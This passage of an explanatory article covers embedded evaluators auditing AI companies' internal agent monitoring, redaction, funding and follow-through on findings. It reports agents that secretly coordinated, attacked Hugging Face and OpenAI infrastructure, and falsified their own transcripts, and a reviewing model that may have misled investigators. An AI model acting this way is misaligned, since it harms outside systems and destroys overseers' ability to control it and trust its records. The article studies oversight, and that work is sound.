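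A documentation-only auditor would see the 90% figure and perhaps a diagram of how the monitor is supposed to work. A black-box auditor would learn nothing about the monitor, because customers' requests don't pass through it. An auditor inside the company can feed a saved transcript of bad behaviour into the live system, see whether an alarm goes off, and read the incident log to find out how long staff took to deal with earlier alarms.

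The company could build a copy of the system for a remote auditor to test. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the auditor would struggle to verify that the copy matched the real system, which changes constantly. They also cite METR's comment that one weakness it found at Anthropic was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

Embedded evaluators can also see models that never reach the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the argument is right in this case, since most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

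### Three assessments in 2026

| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks, described in March | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August | Six days over three visits, 29 July to 16 August |
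| Access | Some of the live systems that monitor internal agents | Codebase, monitor settings, internal documents, about a dozen interviews | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers |
| Main limits | Covered only part of the monitoring | Left out changes already under way | Seven questions; no access to the main model |
| Full report | 26 pages, for Anthropic | 61 pages, for OpenAI | Private report to OpenAI and a public version that it could redact |

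The two monitoring exercises found previously unknown weaknesses and incomplete coverage. METR (2026) judged that none of the weaknesses at Anthropic severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and said Anthropic had since fixed some of these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

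These results also go out of date. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) assesses the system as it stood on 21 July but was published on 22 October, after OpenAI had had three months to change the system.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to find out why.

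They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first report, they raised questions about how the company had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them a third time and gave them a much broader set of about 1,300 transcripts, up from about 285. An auditor working from documents can also ask for more, but knowing what to ask for is much easier when staff can explain the data in person.

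The investigators also tested whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. Any auditor with two independent records of the same events can run a similar check.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, or its planned fixes. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model. The investigators could not query that model, so they could not replay the incident under different conditions the way AISI did with Mythos 5.

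The agents had tampered with some of the records, a problem that financial auditors rarely face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that at least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages. All the falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no sign of more ambitious tampering but could not rule it out. An auditor who relies on an AI company's logs therefore has to ask whether a model could have changed them.

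The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and reading 1,300 transcripts of just one million tokens each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. Some of its summaries described the agents it was reviewing too favorably, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Future auditors could at least have a different company's model check a sample of the work.

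METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports.

### Scope, duration, disclosure and escalation

All three assessments were short and narrow. Charnock and colleagues set out what a more established practice could look like.

| Choice | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
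| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Disclosure | Nothing; a statement that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed public report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No formal route; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government | A senior employee, then the board for serious or unresolved concerns, and in time a government |

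If the monitor misses something, the security controls still limit what an agent can reach. Evaluators would check whether agents have only the permissions their tasks require and whether they could escape the isolated environments they work in. Charnock and colleagues knew of nobody who had yet assessed this from inside a company. Companies may resist such an assessment, since the details would be very useful to an attacker.

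To assess alignment, evaluators would study checkpoints from the middle of training as well as the finished model. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 2% to over 20%, according to a study cited by Charnock and colleagues. A model might later learn to stop writing down such suspicions, and someone who tested only the released version would not know it had ever done so.

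Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. The company could redact sensitive information from the public report but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress.

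Continuous assessment makes it harder for a company to improve its practices just for a visit, and it lets evaluators test whether a fix works. It is also the most expensive option, and evaluators who spend years in one company's office may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Financial auditors face the same risk, and American rules require the lead partners on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. Embedded teams could rotate similarly.

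### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has adopted several of these ideas. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the fullest account of the terms, reports that the team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company encourages staff to talk to team members as they would to colleagues.

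Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are much stronger than those of METR's document-only review the same month, which Anthropic could have blocked.

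OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, each for a more limited task. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

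Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, promised in September. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo has also complained that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that outside researchers think it may reach no definitive finding as a result. Outsiders know about the pilot's limits because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo describe them publicly. This gives readers some idea of how little it would prove if Apollo found nothing.

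### Depending on the host

All these evaluators need a company's invitation to work inside it. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they write that this influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell what a team less dependent on invitations would have written.

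Money is a more familiar source of pressure. METR takes no payment from developers, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

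Payment is probably a smaller problem than the company's power to choose its evaluators and end the arrangement. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. American national banks also pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, but a bank can't replace an examiner it finds too strict, while Anthropic is free not to renew an agreement. A legal right of entry would end the evaluators' dependence on the company's permission, but the Illinois audit law does not clearly create one.

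The host can also influence an audit through redaction. In the public report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That is reassuring if readers trust the investigators, but readers have to rely on their word instead of the evidence.

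There are good reasons for some secrecy. A full account of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help attackers, and perhaps also the company's own agents if they could search for it. Companies also worry about lawsuits; Charnock and colleagues mention that an American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But METR shared even a redacted version of its Anthropic report with only some of its own staff, so very few people outside Anthropic could check the work. A second evaluator with the same clearance could review the full report and publish a short opinion on it without revealing the weaknesses.

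### A small group of evaluators

METR took part in all three assessments, and Redwood Research in two. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of fault, that fault could go unnoticed at several companies. It is also hard to build a large pool of embedded evaluators when each needs vetting, office space and access to trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal with many outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

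The two groups could help each other. An embedded evaluator might find that a model behaves oddly on one kind of task, and outsiders with API access could then test that behaviour in the released version. Outsiders could also report odd behaviour for the embedded team to trace through the training records. This works only if the embedded team can publish enough detail for others to follow up.

### What employees feel free to say

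Interviews are one of the main reasons to have auditors on site, but they are useful only if staff speak openly. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether staff will. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

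The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. A company may reasonably control how staff pass secrets to outsiders, even to a trusted evaluator. But an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to the next evaluator. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They are parties to the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not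 to punish them for sharing it.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects the company against rumour and misunderstanding. It does little harm when records can confirm what an employee said, but more when the only evidence is someone's memory of, for example, a manager brushing aside a warning in a meeting.

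### Whether companies act on the findings

An assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings hardly affect decisions about frontier development.

The record of other outside evaluations is discouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 211 adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company had explicitly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of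 the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having made no such response. Some companies may prefer to fix problems quietly, since a public fix draws attention to the fault. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies can say how much lower.

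Embedded evaluators are in a better position to find out whether a company has fixed a problem, because they can look at the system again after the company says it has. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring, which METR could use to check the repairs OpenAI says it has made since the first.
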